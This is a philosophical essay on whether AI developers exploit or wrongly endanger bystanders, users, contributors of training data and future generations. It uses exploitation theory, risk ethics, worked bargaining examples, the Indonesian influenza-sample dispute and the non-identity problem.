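Ferguson's argument about consent helps the developer most against casual users, and not at all against illustrators whose work it used without asking. The freelance translator is somewhere in between. She understands the terms, but if the developer wrongly deprived her of other work, she could argue that its offer is coercive because it had no right to leave her with nothing.

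The developer could also argue that it was never able to enter fairly. Suppose its investors would not have paid for the system without expecting at least 75 of the 100. A deal that left the exposed with 50 was impossible. The surplus above the least that each side would accept was only 25, and the exposed got 20 of it, so the developer was generous by the standard of an even split. If the investors would have settled for 40, the surplus was 60, an even split would have given the exposed 30, and the developer has kept 10 too much. Like the sponsor under Ballantyne's maximin rule, the developer has a reason to exaggerate this minimum, and the exposed can't easily check it.

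## Whether people who never agreed to a risk can be exploited by it

Most theories of exploitation start from an offer, but a developer makes no offer to a bystander, so she has nothing to accept or refuse. In the standard case, as Ferguson describes it, A offers B something better than B's next best option, and B accepts because it benefits her. Steiner complains in *Exploitation Takes Time* that liberal theories of justice mostly give striking examples of unjust exchanges instead of a model of exploitation.

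Cases without consent are less puzzling, as are harmful ones. *The Paradox of Exploitation* (Ferguson 2013) contrasts stealing a wallet with buying an apple, and we can condemn the theft without a theory of fair shares.

But imposed risk is harder to judge than theft, because a bystander may never lose anything and most of us endanger strangers whenever we drive. Steigleder says in *Risk and Rights* that the few attempts to work out which risks are compatible with people's rights are still only sketches.

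### Endangering people without permission

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines you in a taxi with two members of your family when the bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver asks whether he should jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. You say no. Now suppose he jumps without asking and lands safely. You would be furious, and your complaint would not depend on who gained most from the five minutes, because you would still have it if he waived the fare. Saying that he had exploited you would be odd and would greatly understate the wrong.

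Someone can endanger people without their permission and still not exploit them, because an exploiter has to gain. If a charity built a frontier AI system, gave it away and gained nothing, it would exploit nobody, but it could endanger bystanders as much as a company would.

We can miss this wrong if we count only gains and losses. According to *Risk Ethics*, theories that simply maximise expected utility make no moral distinction between exposing yourself to a danger for some advantage and exposing someone else to it for the same purpose. The worked example doesn't make this distinction either, because it would count the risk as a loss of 10 whether the people exposed had chosen it or the developer had chosen it for them.

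This is a convincing case for a second complaint, but it doesn't show that the first is mistaken, since one act can wrong a person in two ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, for example, that a master may both oppress and exploit his slaves.

### Hosts and parasites

Joel Feinberg did not think exploitation required an agreement. In a 1988 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that in exploitation A always gains by turning some characteristic of B to his own advantage. He adds that this can happen without harm to B, and "despite" her fully voluntary consent. He seems to have regarded the cases with consent as the surprising ones. His definition allows for exploitation with or without harm, and with or without consent.

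| | The victim consents | The victim does not consent |
|---|---|---|
| The victim loses | A casino draws in a gambler it knows to be vulnerable | A master works a slave |
| The victim does not lose | A seller charges a thirsty hiker $1,000 for water | Someone secretly sells a woman's photographs |

A bystander who loses 5 would belong in the top right-hand corner if the developer gains by using something about her, even though her loss is tiny compared with a slave's.

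Van Donselaar's *The Right to Exploit* begins with an English farmer who in 1895 diverted a stream from a town's reservoir to make the town buy him off. The town had agreed to nothing. Van Donselaar, drawing on the philosopher David Gauthier, defines A as a parasite on B if A is better off, and B worse off, than each would have been if the other had not existed or if they had had nothing to do with each other. Wolff, in a review of the book, says this definition describes a tapeworm in a dog rather well.

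He is less sure that it describes exploitation. It leaves out a man in a boat who demands everything a drowning person owns in return for rescue, because the drowning person still gains. It also counts a poor widow as a parasite if a rich person's taxes feed her children. Davidson (2011), in *Parasieten in de milieugebruiksruimte*, likewise finds nothing wrong with supporting people who cannot support themselves. A charge of parasitism therefore requires a reason why the parasite had no claim to the benefit. A developer has no need comparable to the widow's need to feed her children.

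A bigger difficulty is that the definition contains two different comparisons. *Does She Exploit or Doesn't She?* (Widerquist 2024) shows this with two islanders, Crazy and Lazy. The island has four plots of land, and growing one yam takes one plot and one unit of work. Lazy wants one yam and as much free time as possible, while Crazy always prefers more yams. Crazy rents Lazy's half of the island for one yam.

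| | Crazy | Lazy |
|---|---|---|
| Alone on the island | 4 yams, no free time | 1 yam, 3 units of free time |
| Half the land each, no dealings | 2 yams, 2 units of free time | 1 yam, 3 units of free time |
| Crazy rents Lazy's half | 3 yams, no free time | 1 yam, 4 units of free time |

If Lazy did not exist, Crazy would have one more yam, so Lazy is a parasite by the first comparison. If they lived side by side without dealing with each other, she would have one yam fewer, so by the second comparison the rent is an ordinary trade. Widerquist objects that the first comparison holds Lazy responsible for the scarcity of land that his mere existence creates.

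For bystanders to AI, the two comparisons also disagree, but with the answers reversed. If bystanders did not exist, the developer's customers would still pay it and it would be no poorer, so by the first comparison it is not a parasite. By the second comparison it is, because it is richer than it would be if it had to leave bystanders alone. To do that, it would have to make a system that put them in no danger, and safety costs money. In the worked example, even the slower, safer version, which still carries some risk, costs the developer 18. The second comparison seems the right one, since a bystander is complaining about what the developer does to her, not about how her existence affects the developer.

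Gauthier also distinguishes parasites from free riders. A free rider gets a benefit without paying for it, like a shipowner who steers by a lighthouse that other people built. A parasite puts a burden on somebody else, like a factory that fills its neighbours' air with smoke. A developer could be a free rider on the people whose writing it trains on and a parasite on bystanders.

Parasites, who pass costs on to others, may be harder to stop than free riders. In a free rider problem, everyone would do better if everyone contributed, so even free riders have some reason to want a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* calls climate change "worse than that", at least among individuals, because those who pass on the costs would gain nothing if they all restrained themselves. AI developers are in a similar position to the extent that their systems harm people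 outside the industry.

### Using people and endangering them in passing

To exploit someone, you have to gain from her, not just gain while she suffers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this condition strictly. Marxists say that employers can pay low wages because unemployed people are waiting to take the jobs. Even if that is true, according to the encyclopedia, the employers exploit the people they hire and not the unemployed. Bystanders look even less like victims of exploitation, since the developer doesn't need them at all, just as a man who lights a bonfire on a windy day doesn't need the neighbour whose house he may burn down.

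Suppose instead that he tips his rubbish over her fence to avoid paying someone to take it away. He now seems to be using her, or at least her garden. In Feinberg's terms, he turns one of her characteristics to his advantage, her inability to make him pay. A developer does something similar if it releases the fast version because the people it endangers cannot charge it for the danger.

This reasoning seems to imply that every reckless driver exploits pedestrians, since he saves two minutes and they can't charge him either. But he seems reckless rather than exploitative. A haulage company that sets a timetable its drivers can keep only by speeding through a village is different, because it profits from the villagers' weakness every day and its prices depend on it. A developer resembles the haulage company if it knows of a safer option and repeatedly rejects it to save money. If it has no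 safer option, or couldn't have known about the danger, it is more like the man with the bonfire, although he was at fault for not checking the wind.

Developers may also use bystanders more directly. Häggström points out that no finite amount of testing can cover every situation in which a model will be used, and that people tend to keep discovering new capabilities in frontier models for many months after release. Part of the testing therefore happens in public. If criminals attack a hospital with an AI system and the developer uses what it learns to improve its next product, the patients have in effect been test subjects. This is true even though the developer would much rather the attack had never happened, just as a drug company uses its trial participants even though it would rather they had no side effects.

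### Paying for the risk

If the developer in the worked example paid the people exposed to the risk the 10 that it costs them, they would have 30 and the developer's gain would fall from 80 to 70. One-eighth of its current gain therefore comes from not compensating them.

A claim to this 10 is more modest than a claim to half the surplus and easier to defend, because it requires only the principle that people who impose a risk on others should compensate them for it, not a theory of how to divide gains. Both users and bystanders can make this claim. A woman who subscribes to a chatbot accepts the terms for her own use, but most of the risk to her comes from what other people do with AI, and she would still bear that risk if she cancelled.

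Ensuring only that no group loses would cost much less. In the earlier breakdown, a third of the exposed are bystanders, who each lose 5, so fully compensating them would cost the developer about 1.7 of its 80. These figures are invented, but the cost will be low whenever the total gain is large and only a minority lose, each by a little.

Payment would not necessarily make anyone safer. A developer that had to pay for the risk would net 70 from the fast version and 60 from the slower, safer one, so it would still choose the fast one. It would switch only if the expected harm from the fast version exceeded 20. The people exposed would average 30 with either version, but anyone who would rather be safe than compensated would still have a complaint.

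Paying the right people is also hard. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson 2004) describes three chemicals that each affect 1,000 people.

| Chemical | Disease | Rate without the chemical | Rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A rare liver cancer | Close to 0% | 0.5% |
| B | Leukaemia | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| C | Lung cancer | 10.0% | 10.5% |

Chemicals A, B and C each cause about five extra cases. Anyone who gets the liver cancer can attribute it to A. With B, researchers can detect the increase but can't tell which of the 15 or so patients would have been ill anyway. With C, they can't distinguish the increase from chance. If a company responsible for all three chemicals had to pay only victims who could prove their case, it would compensate about five of the roughly 15 people it harmed.

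Some harm from AI will be like the liver cancer, but a lot of it will probably be like the other two. A man who loses his savings to a fraudster can rarely show that the fraud would have failed without AI. To pay for all of the risk, a developer would have to pay people in advance or contribute to a common fund.

Someone also has to decide that the figure is 10. Hansson notes that, for non-experts, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of a risk. Here the developer knows the most about the system and also gains the most from a low estimate.

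Bystanders could be owed this money even if nobody had exploited them. *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan* discusses the principle that those who have benefited from a wrong may have to help pay for the harm it does. If endangering bystanders is a wrong, a casual user who gains 50 might owe them something, though it would be absurd to say that she exploits them. Accusing the developer of exploitation means also claiming that it kept the money because bystanders had no way to demand it.

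### Work that nobody paid for

The people whose work trains AI models have a more straightforward complaint, because developers plainly do use them. Williams (2026) argues in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* that AI companies exploit the "information commons", the knowledge and culture that everybody shares and nobody owns. He compares this with the enclosure movement in England, in which landowners turned common land into private property between about 1600 and 1800.

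Williams cites a 2025 estimate that the training material would be the most expensive part of a model if developers had to pay for its production, and he concludes that the material is responsible for most of the model's value. This doesn't follow, because the cost of producing something doesn't measure the value it adds. Most of the text existed for years before anyone could turn it into a chatbot, and developers who draw on much the same public text produce models of different quality. The text is necessary for the model, but so are the engineers and the chips, so we can't divide the value by asking which inputs are necessary.

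His point about payment is stronger. He estimates that the people who built the commons have received low billions of dollars, most of it from Anthropic's settlement of about $1.5 billion with book authors. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in that much in about five days, judging by their revenue for the third quarter of 2026. Both companies have operating losses, but they still pay chip makers, and the losses don't explain why writers should supply their work for free.

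Most contributors didn't agree to this use, either. Williams says there is no way to poll everyone who has written something on the internet. Even explicit permission may cover less than it seems to. *Can AI be Consentful?* gives the example of a voice actor who lets a company train a model on recordings of his voice to narrate audiobooks. The model could later be used to make his voice endorse a politician. He couldn't easily withdraw his permission, because his recordings would still influence the model.

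The obvious reply is that knowledge, unlike a field, does not run out. Training on an encyclopedia leaves it intact, just as a driver who follows another car's taillights through fog takes nothing from that car. Developers also add to the commons, and Williams himself mentions a "staggering array" of new mathematical results. He considers comparing AI companies with fertiliser companies, which sell something that makes the land more productive, but rejects the comparison mainly because scholars mostly don't work for profit, while the companies hope to make fortunes. This answer is weak, because a poor farmer can benefit from fertiliser however rich its maker becomes. What matters is whether the farmer gets enough in return for whatever he contributed.

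Williams has better evidence about the damage. Wikipedia has banned nearly all contributions written with language models because so many were unacceptable, and he cites a finding of more than 10,000 untrustworthy biomedical articles in 2025. Volunteer editors and reviewers have to sort through this material. If so, developers free ride on the volunteers' work and also profit from products that make it harder. However, users submit the bad articles, and nobody seems to have measured whether the commons has gained or lost overall.

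Even a large gain in shared knowledge might not compensate an individual contributor. A mathematical proof is available to everyone, including people who contributed nothing, and it won't replace an illustrator's lost commissions. Giving the finished model away might be the most direct way to contribute back to shared knowledge, but it could also increase the danger to bystanders.

### A fair system of risks

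Sven Ove Hansson has also proposed a test for imposed risks that requires neither a trade nor consent. He starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but this right can be overridden if the risk is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Road traffic is a plausible example. Drivers endanger each other, but they can all get to work, and even someone who never drives can call an ambulance.

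Hansson's test looks much like the one that Wertheimer and others apply to trades. Both require that each person gain and that the gains be fair. A system that left every bystander slightly better off but gave nearly all the remaining gains to the developer would resemble mutually beneficial exploitation, and it would probably fail Hansson's test because the gains were shared unfairly. Both tests are difficult to apply because we still need to know which shares are equitable.

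The two tests start from opposite assumptions, though. A seller is normally free to keep his goods, so we have to explain why he can't sell them on any terms the buyer accepts. On Hansson's view, a developer has no such freedom, because other people have a right that it not endanger them. It must justify the risk before any question about terms arises. The developer can't defend itself with the non-worseness claim, because that claim starts from a right not to deal with people, and the developer has to justify endangering them. It could also fail the test without profiting, as could the charity that gave its system away. Describing Hansson's test as exploitation theory without the trade is therefore only partly accurate.

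The release in the earlier breakdown fails immediately because bystanders lose. If the developer paid them enough to make them better off, the next question would be whether the arrangement was equitable. One reason to doubt it is that a villager never puts a developer at comparable risk, whereas drivers endanger one another.

It seems reasonable to let people's gains from a wider system justify a risk only if those gains depend on taking that risk. Vaccines were available before frontier AI, so they can't justify its risks. A developer could reply that the relevant system is modern technology as a whole, but then almost any new danger would pass the test, since the villager's gains from vaccines and electricity would outweigh it. Applying the test to each release separately would rule out almost every release, because somebody will always lose.

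### Asking everyone

Häggström is more interested in who gave permission. Writing shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5, he says that Sam Altman, its chief executive, had asked very few people, perhaps nobody, for permission to risk their lives. He grants that the medical idea of informed consent is hard to apply to projects that affect everyone. If each person had a veto, no large project could go ahead, but without one people could not opt out, so it would be wrong to speak of informed consent.

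He therefore asks for democratic consent from the whole population. This would require elections with AI risk as a central issue and voters who were well informed about it, and he says we have neither. He estimates that the risk of extinction is well above 10%, which many people would dispute, but his case for consent does not depend on that estimate, because the taxi driver had to ask even when the risk was 1%.

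As with a group veto, the majority could still outvote bystanders, and a national election would not give foreigners a say. A majority's permission therefore can't replace Hansson's requirement that the risk work to each person's advantage. Permission is still needed alongside that requirement, because somebody has to judge whether the system is fair, and the developer is a poor choice.

What people are asked to approve also matters. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said in 2023 that he would accept a 2% risk of extinction from AI development. Häggström, discussing Aaronson's statement, warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. At 2% per release, extinction would become more likely than survival by the 35th release. Voters could accept each release without ever accepting the total risk, so they would need to vote on a limit for the whole series.

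### What a fair share would leave unrepaired

The charge of exploitation fits contributors best. The developer uses and profits from what they made, and in most cases has neither asked their permission nor paid them. The charge is serious in the case of an illustrator who has lost her livelihood, but trivial for someone who once posted a few restaurant reviews and now uses a chatbot for free. Whether it fits users depends on the terms they accepted and how freely they accepted them.

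Bystanders' main complaint is that the developer endangered them without permission, and that complaint would hold even if the developer had gained nothing. They have a secondary complaint of exploitation if the developer knowingly saves money by leaving them with the risk, or if it learns from their misfortunes and sells the result.

A fair share would resolve most of a contributor's complaint, but not the complaint of an artist who would have refused at any price. Whether it resolves a bystander's complaint depends largely on how the developer pays. In the earlier case, where ten people each get benefits of 30 and one of them will lose 100, the developer can spend 100 in either of two ways.

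| | Nine people each finish with | One person finishes with |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | 30 | −70 |
| 10 to everyone in advance | 40 | −60 |
| 100 to the person who is harmed | 30 | 30 |

Both payments raise the average from 20 to 30, but the first leaves the unlucky person much worse off than the others. The second makes up for her loss if somebody can identify her and money can compensate for what happened. Money can't compensate her if she dies, though her family may welcome it. If the harm is the extinction that Häggström fears, nobody will be left to receive a payment.

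## Future generations and whole populations that cannot bargain

A bystander cannot make a developer pay her for exposing her to risk, because the developer would release the system even if she refused, and she would be in as much danger as before. The same is true of every other bystander, so a million people who each refuse separately have no more bargaining power than one person.

Giving each exposed person a veto would overcorrect. Suppose ten people are exposed, each can block the release, and a unit of gain is worth the same to everyone. If they and the developer divide a surplus of 100 using Nash's bargaining solution, each of the eleven gets about 9, so the ten people get about 91 in total. With a million people, the developer would get almost nothing and would have no reason to build the system. Yet if the ten appointed one person to bargain for all of them, they would get only 50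 in total. It would be odd if a fair share depended on the number of negotiators, which is one reason to be wary of inferring what is fair from an imaginary bargain.

### What people could refuse

Suppose instead that one negotiator represents everyone exposed to the risk, and that the developer can pay them. The fast version has the largest surplus, so two rational parties would agree to release it and argue only about the payment. Under Nash's solution, each party gets what it would have had without an agreement, plus half of what the agreement adds.

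| If talks fail, the exposed can | Exposed / developer without agreement | Added by agreeing | Final split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block any release | 0 / 0 | 100 | 50 / 50 |
| Insist on the slower, safer version | 28 / 62 | 10 | 33 / 67 |
| Demand payment for the risk | 30 / 70 | 0 | 30 / 70 |
| Do nothing | 20 / 80 | 0 | 20 / 80 |

In the second row, the developer pays the exposed people 13 for permission to release the fast version. It could threaten to release nothing if they insisted on the safer version, but they would have little reason to believe the threat, because the developer would lose 62 by carrying it out.

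All four splits are correct solutions to a bargaining problem. A developer could truthfully say that rational people exposed to the risk would have settled for 20, but only because they had no power to refuse. If the developer doubled the expected harm to 20, the exposed people would net 10, and by the same reasoning they would have settled for that. We therefore have to decide what people have a right to refuse before we can judge fairness by the bargain they would strike.

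A right to block any release is hard to defend if everyone exposed to its risks would gain from it. Hansson's right not to be exposed to risk is not a veto, because a fair system of risks can override it. But people who dislike a release usually cannot legally stop it, though they may be able to sue if it injures them. If they also had no moral right to refuse, a developer could impose any danger it liked.

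A right to insist on the safer version seems more plausible, since people may have to put up with dangers that nobody can avoid but not with those that a developer could easily remove. The difficulty is deciding what counts as "easily". Learned Hand, an American judge, proposed in 1947 that failing to take a precaution is negligent only if the burden of taking it is less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Here the safer version leaves the developer 18 worse off and spares the exposed 8, so by Hand's test the developer may choose the fast one. But the test assumes that one person's gain can cancel another's loss, which is what the exposed are complaining about.

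Someone who accepts Hand's test for deciding which version to release can still think that the developer should pay for the harm. A right to that payment would give the exposed 30, and a right to insist on the safer version would give them 33. The two rights lead to nearly the same split in this example, and 20 is at least 10 too little under either.

### Who may speak for them

An elected government is the obvious negotiator, because it can pass a law that makes a moral right to refuse enforceable. But it also wants tax revenue and perhaps military uses of AI, and it may spend the payment on the wrong people. If the government in the earlier breakdown obtained 13 per exposed person and gave it all to the users, who are a third of those exposed, each user would go from 50 to 89 and each bystander would still lose 5.

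Foreign bystanders would have to rely on their own governments, but a small country that demanded much would probably lose the developer's investment to a neighbour, as London and Zollman predicted for communities competing to host drug trials. *Benefit sharing* recommends that negotiators in medical research look for people who may bear the research's burdens but have no say, especially women in poorer countries. This is good advice for a village, but for a few billion bystanders, a panel chosen by lot might do something similar, although it would have no power unless governments gave it some.

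### The influenza samples that Indonesia withheld

In 2007 Indonesia, one of the countries worst affected by H5N1 bird flu, found a way to bargain by withholding its influenza samples. Countries routinely send these samples to laboratories that work with the World Health Organization (WHO), and companies use them to develop vaccines. Indonesia's government complained that foreign companies were turning such samples into vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. After negotiations, WHO's members adopted a framework in 2011 under which countries share influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic, and manufacturers that receive them sign contracts to provide something in return, such as vaccine doses for WHO to distribute.

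Indonesia had leverage because other people needed its samples and could not easily replace them. It also had a legal argument, because according to *Benefit sharing*, the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity recognised states' sovereignty over their genetic resources. Under the older idea that plants and genes are a common heritage, companies had patented what others shared for free. Treating a deadly virus as a national resource is a little strange, but Indonesia did not have to win that argument while it still had the samples.

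Unlike walking away from a shop, withholding the virus samples also put others at risk, including poor countries with the same grievance, because researchers need recent samples to see how a virus is changing.

WHO's members have since tried to extend the exchange of samples for benefits to other diseases. They adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, according to WHO, but left the details of this exchange to an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing". Countries can't sign and ratify the agreement until the annex is finished, and in May 2026 the negotiators asked for up to another year (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*). In September they had still not reached consensus, although their positions were converging (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). Their draft included a note leaving open whether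 to exclude influenza viruses, presumably because the 2011 framework already covers them. By November they aimed to have the annex ready for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

Part of the dispute is over whether users can access genetic sequences anonymously, as developed countries want, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Poorer countries would then share their data with no guarantee of getting the resulting vaccines, since nobody could tell which company owed them anything. Sequences also weaken the kind of leverage Indonesia had from withholding samples, because a country cannot take back a sequence that others have copied.

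Contributors to AI training are in much the same position. Developers already have copies of their old work, and an illustrator often cannot find out whether hers was used. Contributors could still withhold new work, and publishers and large platforms that control a lot of it have more leverage than a single illustrator. Users could withhold their money if enough of them acted together. Bystanders have nothing that a developer needs, so their best hope is a government that controls something the developer needs, such as land, electricity or access to customers.

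### People who do not exist yet

Future people have even less to bargain with, because they can't boycott a product, vote or withhold anything that people today need. *Future Generations* (2009) recounts Joseph Addison's story of an old college fellow who, when asked to do something for posterity, answered that he "would fain see Posterity do something for us".

Christopher Bertram thinks we can exploit them anyway. As Brouwer (2025), in *Exploiting Posterity*, sets out his view, people exploit others when two conditions hold:

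- they are linked together in cooperation;
- the rewards of the cooperation are not proportional to the effort each side contributes.

People can cooperate across generations, as supporters of a football club do when they keep it going, though most of them never meet. Mulkeen (2023), in *Intergenerational Exploitation*, gives the case of a generation that neglects its infrastructure and leaves its successors to pay for the repairs. On Bertram's view, that generation exploits its successors, just as a worker who shirks exploits his colleagues. A generation that took the profits from AI systems with poor safeguards, and left later people to make those systems safe, would be doing much the same.

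Brouwer objects that Bertram never explains what it takes to be linked in cooperation. Members of a football club clearly are, but it is less clear that someone born in 2100 is cooperating with a company that closed in 2040. Brouwer also doubts that proportion is what matters. The man at the desert pit would still seem to be exploiting the woman if he paid her in proportion to her effort but she had to work for him for the rest of her life.

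A more basic objection is that exploiters get something from their victims, and people who don't exist yet have nothing to give. Vrousalis concludes that one generation cannot exploit another it never overlaps with, because labour does not "flow backwards in time". Rendall (2011), in *Non-identity, Sufficiency and Exploitation*, partly agrees. We can ruin the environment without using our descendants at all, so he thinks it may be more accurate to say that we exploit our position at their expense, though he makes an important exception for debt.

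Because generations overlap, a government can borrow from people alive today and have later taxpayers repay them or their heirs, and each generation can pass part of the debt on to the next. David Gauthier, quoted in *Mutual advantage contractarianism and future generations* (1999), argues more generally that everyone cooperates with some older and some younger people, which indirectly links even the most distant generations.

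Share prices work in a similar way. If profits were the same every year and investors wanted the 10% return assumed earlier, about $186 billion of OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation would be for profits more than 20 years away. Some of those profits would have to come from customers who have not been born. A founder who sells her shares now is paid partly for what those customers are expected to spend. Wiseman (2025), in *On synchronic direct intergenerational reciprocity*, denies that benefiting from future people's expected economic activity is the kind of relation that theories of justice as reciprocity require. He may well be right, but an exploiter only has to gain from his victims, who don't have to be his partners.

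### Paying for what earlier people did

Mulkeen raises a further objection to her own account of public debt, that leaving the debt to later generations seems more like theft than exploitation, as when someone slips out of a restaurant and leaves the other diners to pay his bill. She replies that later generations get something from the loan, such as protection from a disease. She adopts James Madison's test, from a letter to Thomas Jefferson, that the debts against later generations should not exceed what earlier ones advanced to them. In her view, a generation exploits its successors if it fails this test and also neglects its responsibility to help change the institutions that allow it to do so.

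On consent, Mulkeen borrows John Locke's idea that people tacitly consent to a country's laws by growing up and staying there. David Hume compared this to saying that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority because he doesn't jump into the sea. Mulkeen answers that having no good alternative doesn't always invalidate consent, since a patient who will die without an amputation can still agree to one. This answer may work for a loan that paid for vaccines against a disease already spreading, but it works less well for a risk that a developer created, because the surgeon who amputates did not cause the patient's illness.

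John Broome and Duncan Foley have proposed that future people should pay us to protect them. In their example, a city pollutes a river and harms another city downstream. Both can gain if the downstream city pays the upstream city to pollute less. For climate change, they suggest a World Climate Bank, which would borrow to pay for clean energy, compensate people alive today for any losses and leave the debt to their descendants.

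Whether it is fair to leave the bill for a precaution to future generations depends on which side has the right to decide if it is taken. Suppose a precaution would cost people today 10 and spare their descendants a loss of 40. If people today have a right to skip it, the Nash bargaining solution is for the descendants to pay them 25, which covers the cost and gives them half of the surplus of 30. If the descendants have a right to the precaution, people today must pay the 10 themselves. Broome grants that leaving the bill to the future may be unjust but, after decades of ineffective negotiations, prefers it to doing nothing. Brouwer replies that the arrangement can benefit both sides and still be exploitative, because people today would be profiting from their power over people who cannot resist it.

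Every generation has this sort of power over later ones, so nobody can end the domination, and Brouwer aims to reduce it. He suggests an ombudsman who would represent future people's likely interests. The ombudsman would help if he could delay a dangerous release, but not if he could only publish reports. Future people also cannot dismiss an ombudsman who serves them badly, so somebody else would have to check his work.

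### Why nobody may be worse off

Suppose a developer releases the fast version, and its risks ruin the lives of people born a century later. Those people probably would not have existed if the developer had released the safer version, so it is hard for them to claim that the safer version would have left them better off.

Rendall illustrates this with a country that builds nuclear weapons instead of a larger army. Young men who would have been soldiers take other jobs and meet different women, or meet the same ones at different times, so different children are born. Those children have children with others in the population, and within a few generations almost everyone is someone who would not otherwise have been born. After eight peaceful generations, a war leaves the survivors' descendants in a brutal and polluted world. If their lives are still worth living, the decision has not made them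 worse off, because without it they would never have lived.

Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. A technology that changes where people work and whom they meet would presumably have the same effect as the weapons. The problem does not arise for people who are already alive. A child born this year could still be alive in 2110, so much of the harm from AI could fall on people with an ordinary complaint.

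The problem also weakens the developer's defence. If the developer cannot have made people born in 2130 worse off, it also cannot have made them richer than they would otherwise have been. It could say that it benefited them by causing them to exist, but then it would be taking credit for their whole lives.

### The child sold into slavery

In Gregory Kavka's best-known example, a couple agree to have a child and sell him into slavery, under a contract that makes it impossible to free him. His life will be hard but worth living, and if they could have asked him beforehand, he might have agreed to the terms in order to be born. They have not made him worse off than he would have been otherwise, yet they seem to have wronged him terribly.

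According to Rendall, Kavka gives two explanations. The first is that a slave's life falls below a minimum that everyone should have. The second is that the couple use their power over whether the boy exists to impose unfair terms on him, like someone who finds water in a drought and sells it for a fortune. If the hiker's bargain is unfair despite her desperate agreement to it, the boy's imaginary agreement does not make his fair either.

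Another of Kavka's examples isolates the complaint about how benefits are divided. A woman takes a pill that makes sex more pleasurable but causes her child to be born with, say, a missing thumb. The pill also delays conception slightly, so without it a different child would have been born. Her child can have a perfectly good life, but Rendall says she has taken more than her share of the benefits of their relationship.

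Parfit replied that Kavka's argument does not extend to using up resources or burying nuclear waste, since people who do these things are not using their descendants. Rendall answers that Kavka objects to unfair terms as well as to using people. He discusses a boy who gets cancer from the pollution of a chemical company, Acme. The boy's parents met at Acme's plant, so he would not have existed without it. Unlike the slave's parents, who created their son, Acme only affected which child was born, and people do that all the time without charging for it. You don't owe anything to a person who delayed your mother for five minutes in a supermarket, even if you exist because of the delay.

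A developer is much more like Acme than like the parents. It would be absurd for a developer to claim a share of somebody's life because its product changed the day on which her grandparents met.

The boy might still say he is glad to be alive and forgives Acme, and Jeff McMahan suggests such gladness could amount to waiving a right after the event. Rendall compares this to a city with 10 flats and 1,000 applicants. If tenants can give up their right to a habitable flat, the most desperate will accept the worst conditions. Each successful tenant may be glad of the chance, but landlords get more than they should and tenants as a group get less. A law that prevents anyone from waiving the right protects the group, and Rendall thinks future people's rights should work the same way.

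Unlike the applicants who lose out, however, people who are never born lose nothing. Rendall accepts that in non-identity cases the injustice is impersonal, because future people as a class receive less than they deserve even though no individual is worse off. This comes close to what Feinberg called a free-floating evil, and it is hard to say whom the exploiter has exploited. Kavka's example is more convincing because it involves a particular boy whose parents have taken his freedom. People born in 2130 could make a similar complaint if a developer profited by leaving them with a danger that it should have removed.

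### Inherited wealth and inherited risk

Suppose AI also makes later generations very rich. By Madison's test, they have no complaint if the benefits they inherit outweigh the burdens. This is reasonable for a bridge built with borrowed money, because the taxpayers who repay the loan can also drive across it. The wealth and the risk from AI may not fall to the same people.

In the following example, the figures show the resources each person in a later generation would have, and 50 is enough for a decent life.

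| | If all goes well | If there is a catastrophe | Chance of catastrophe | Average | Chance of having enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast development | 200 | 10 | 10% | 181 | 90% |
| Slower development | 120 | 10 | 1% | 118.9 | 99% |

Fast development is much better on average, but that average counts the 200 that people will have only if nothing goes wrong. If there is a catastrophe, the survivors have 10, and they can't cover their losses with the 200 they would otherwise have had.

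Rendall would choose slower development because he thinks ensuring that people have enough comes before making them richer. When outcomes are uncertain, he would maximise the expected proportion of people who have enough. A defender of fast development could answer that delay also leaves people in poverty. If delay left 12% of one generation without enough, slower development would be worse for that generation. But if a catastrophe would also ruin the next 99 generations, the extra 9% chance of it under fast development is an expected loss of 9 generations, compared with about an eighth of one generation from delay. The defender's answer is much stronger if later people could recover quickly.

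It also matters who inherits the wealth, because a developer's shares go to its owners' heirs while everyone inherits the risk. A public fund could spread the money more widely and, if its assets would survive a disaster, help the people who most needed it. But the fund would not justify a danger that the developer could have avoided while producing the same wealth.

If AI killed everyone, no later generation would inherit the wealth or the risk, and nobody can exploit people who never exist. Many people would still regard the loss of those future lives as one of the worst things about extinction. If they are right, a theory of exploitation can't explain why.

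## What the research standards would ask of AI developers

Most people exposed to AI risk cannot set a price for bearing it, but someone else could set a minimum for them. Ethics committees and international guidelines do something similar for participants in medical trials and for the communities that host the trials. OpenAI, Anthropic and a US senator have all proposed ways of sharing AI wealth, and we can judge these proposals by the same standards.

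### How far a release resembles a trial

In both cases, some people bear a risk and others own what comes of it, including any lessons from accidents.

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of it to judge its risks and benefits well, and he regards introducing it as an experiment on society. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016) adapts research ethics into sixteen conditions for such experiments. Whoever runs one should contain the risks, scale up gradually, monitor the results and be able to stop. A democratically legitimate body should approve it, and the people exposed should be able to influence it and withdraw from it. Van de Poel also asks for a fair distribution of hazards and benefits but does not require each person's consent.

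A developer scales up gradually when it tries a system on a few testers first. It can also switch off a system it runs on its own computers, but it can't recall model weights it has published. Bystanders have no way to withdraw from the risk.

Under the research standards, an ethics committee can also refuse a trial before it starts. In September 2026, leading American developers signed an accord on safety controls that Donald Trump called morally binding. According to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, they have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and an independent committee is due to meet by 31 January 2027 to assess whether they are complying. These checks on whether companies keep their promises are worth having, but they are different from deciding whether a company may impose the risk.

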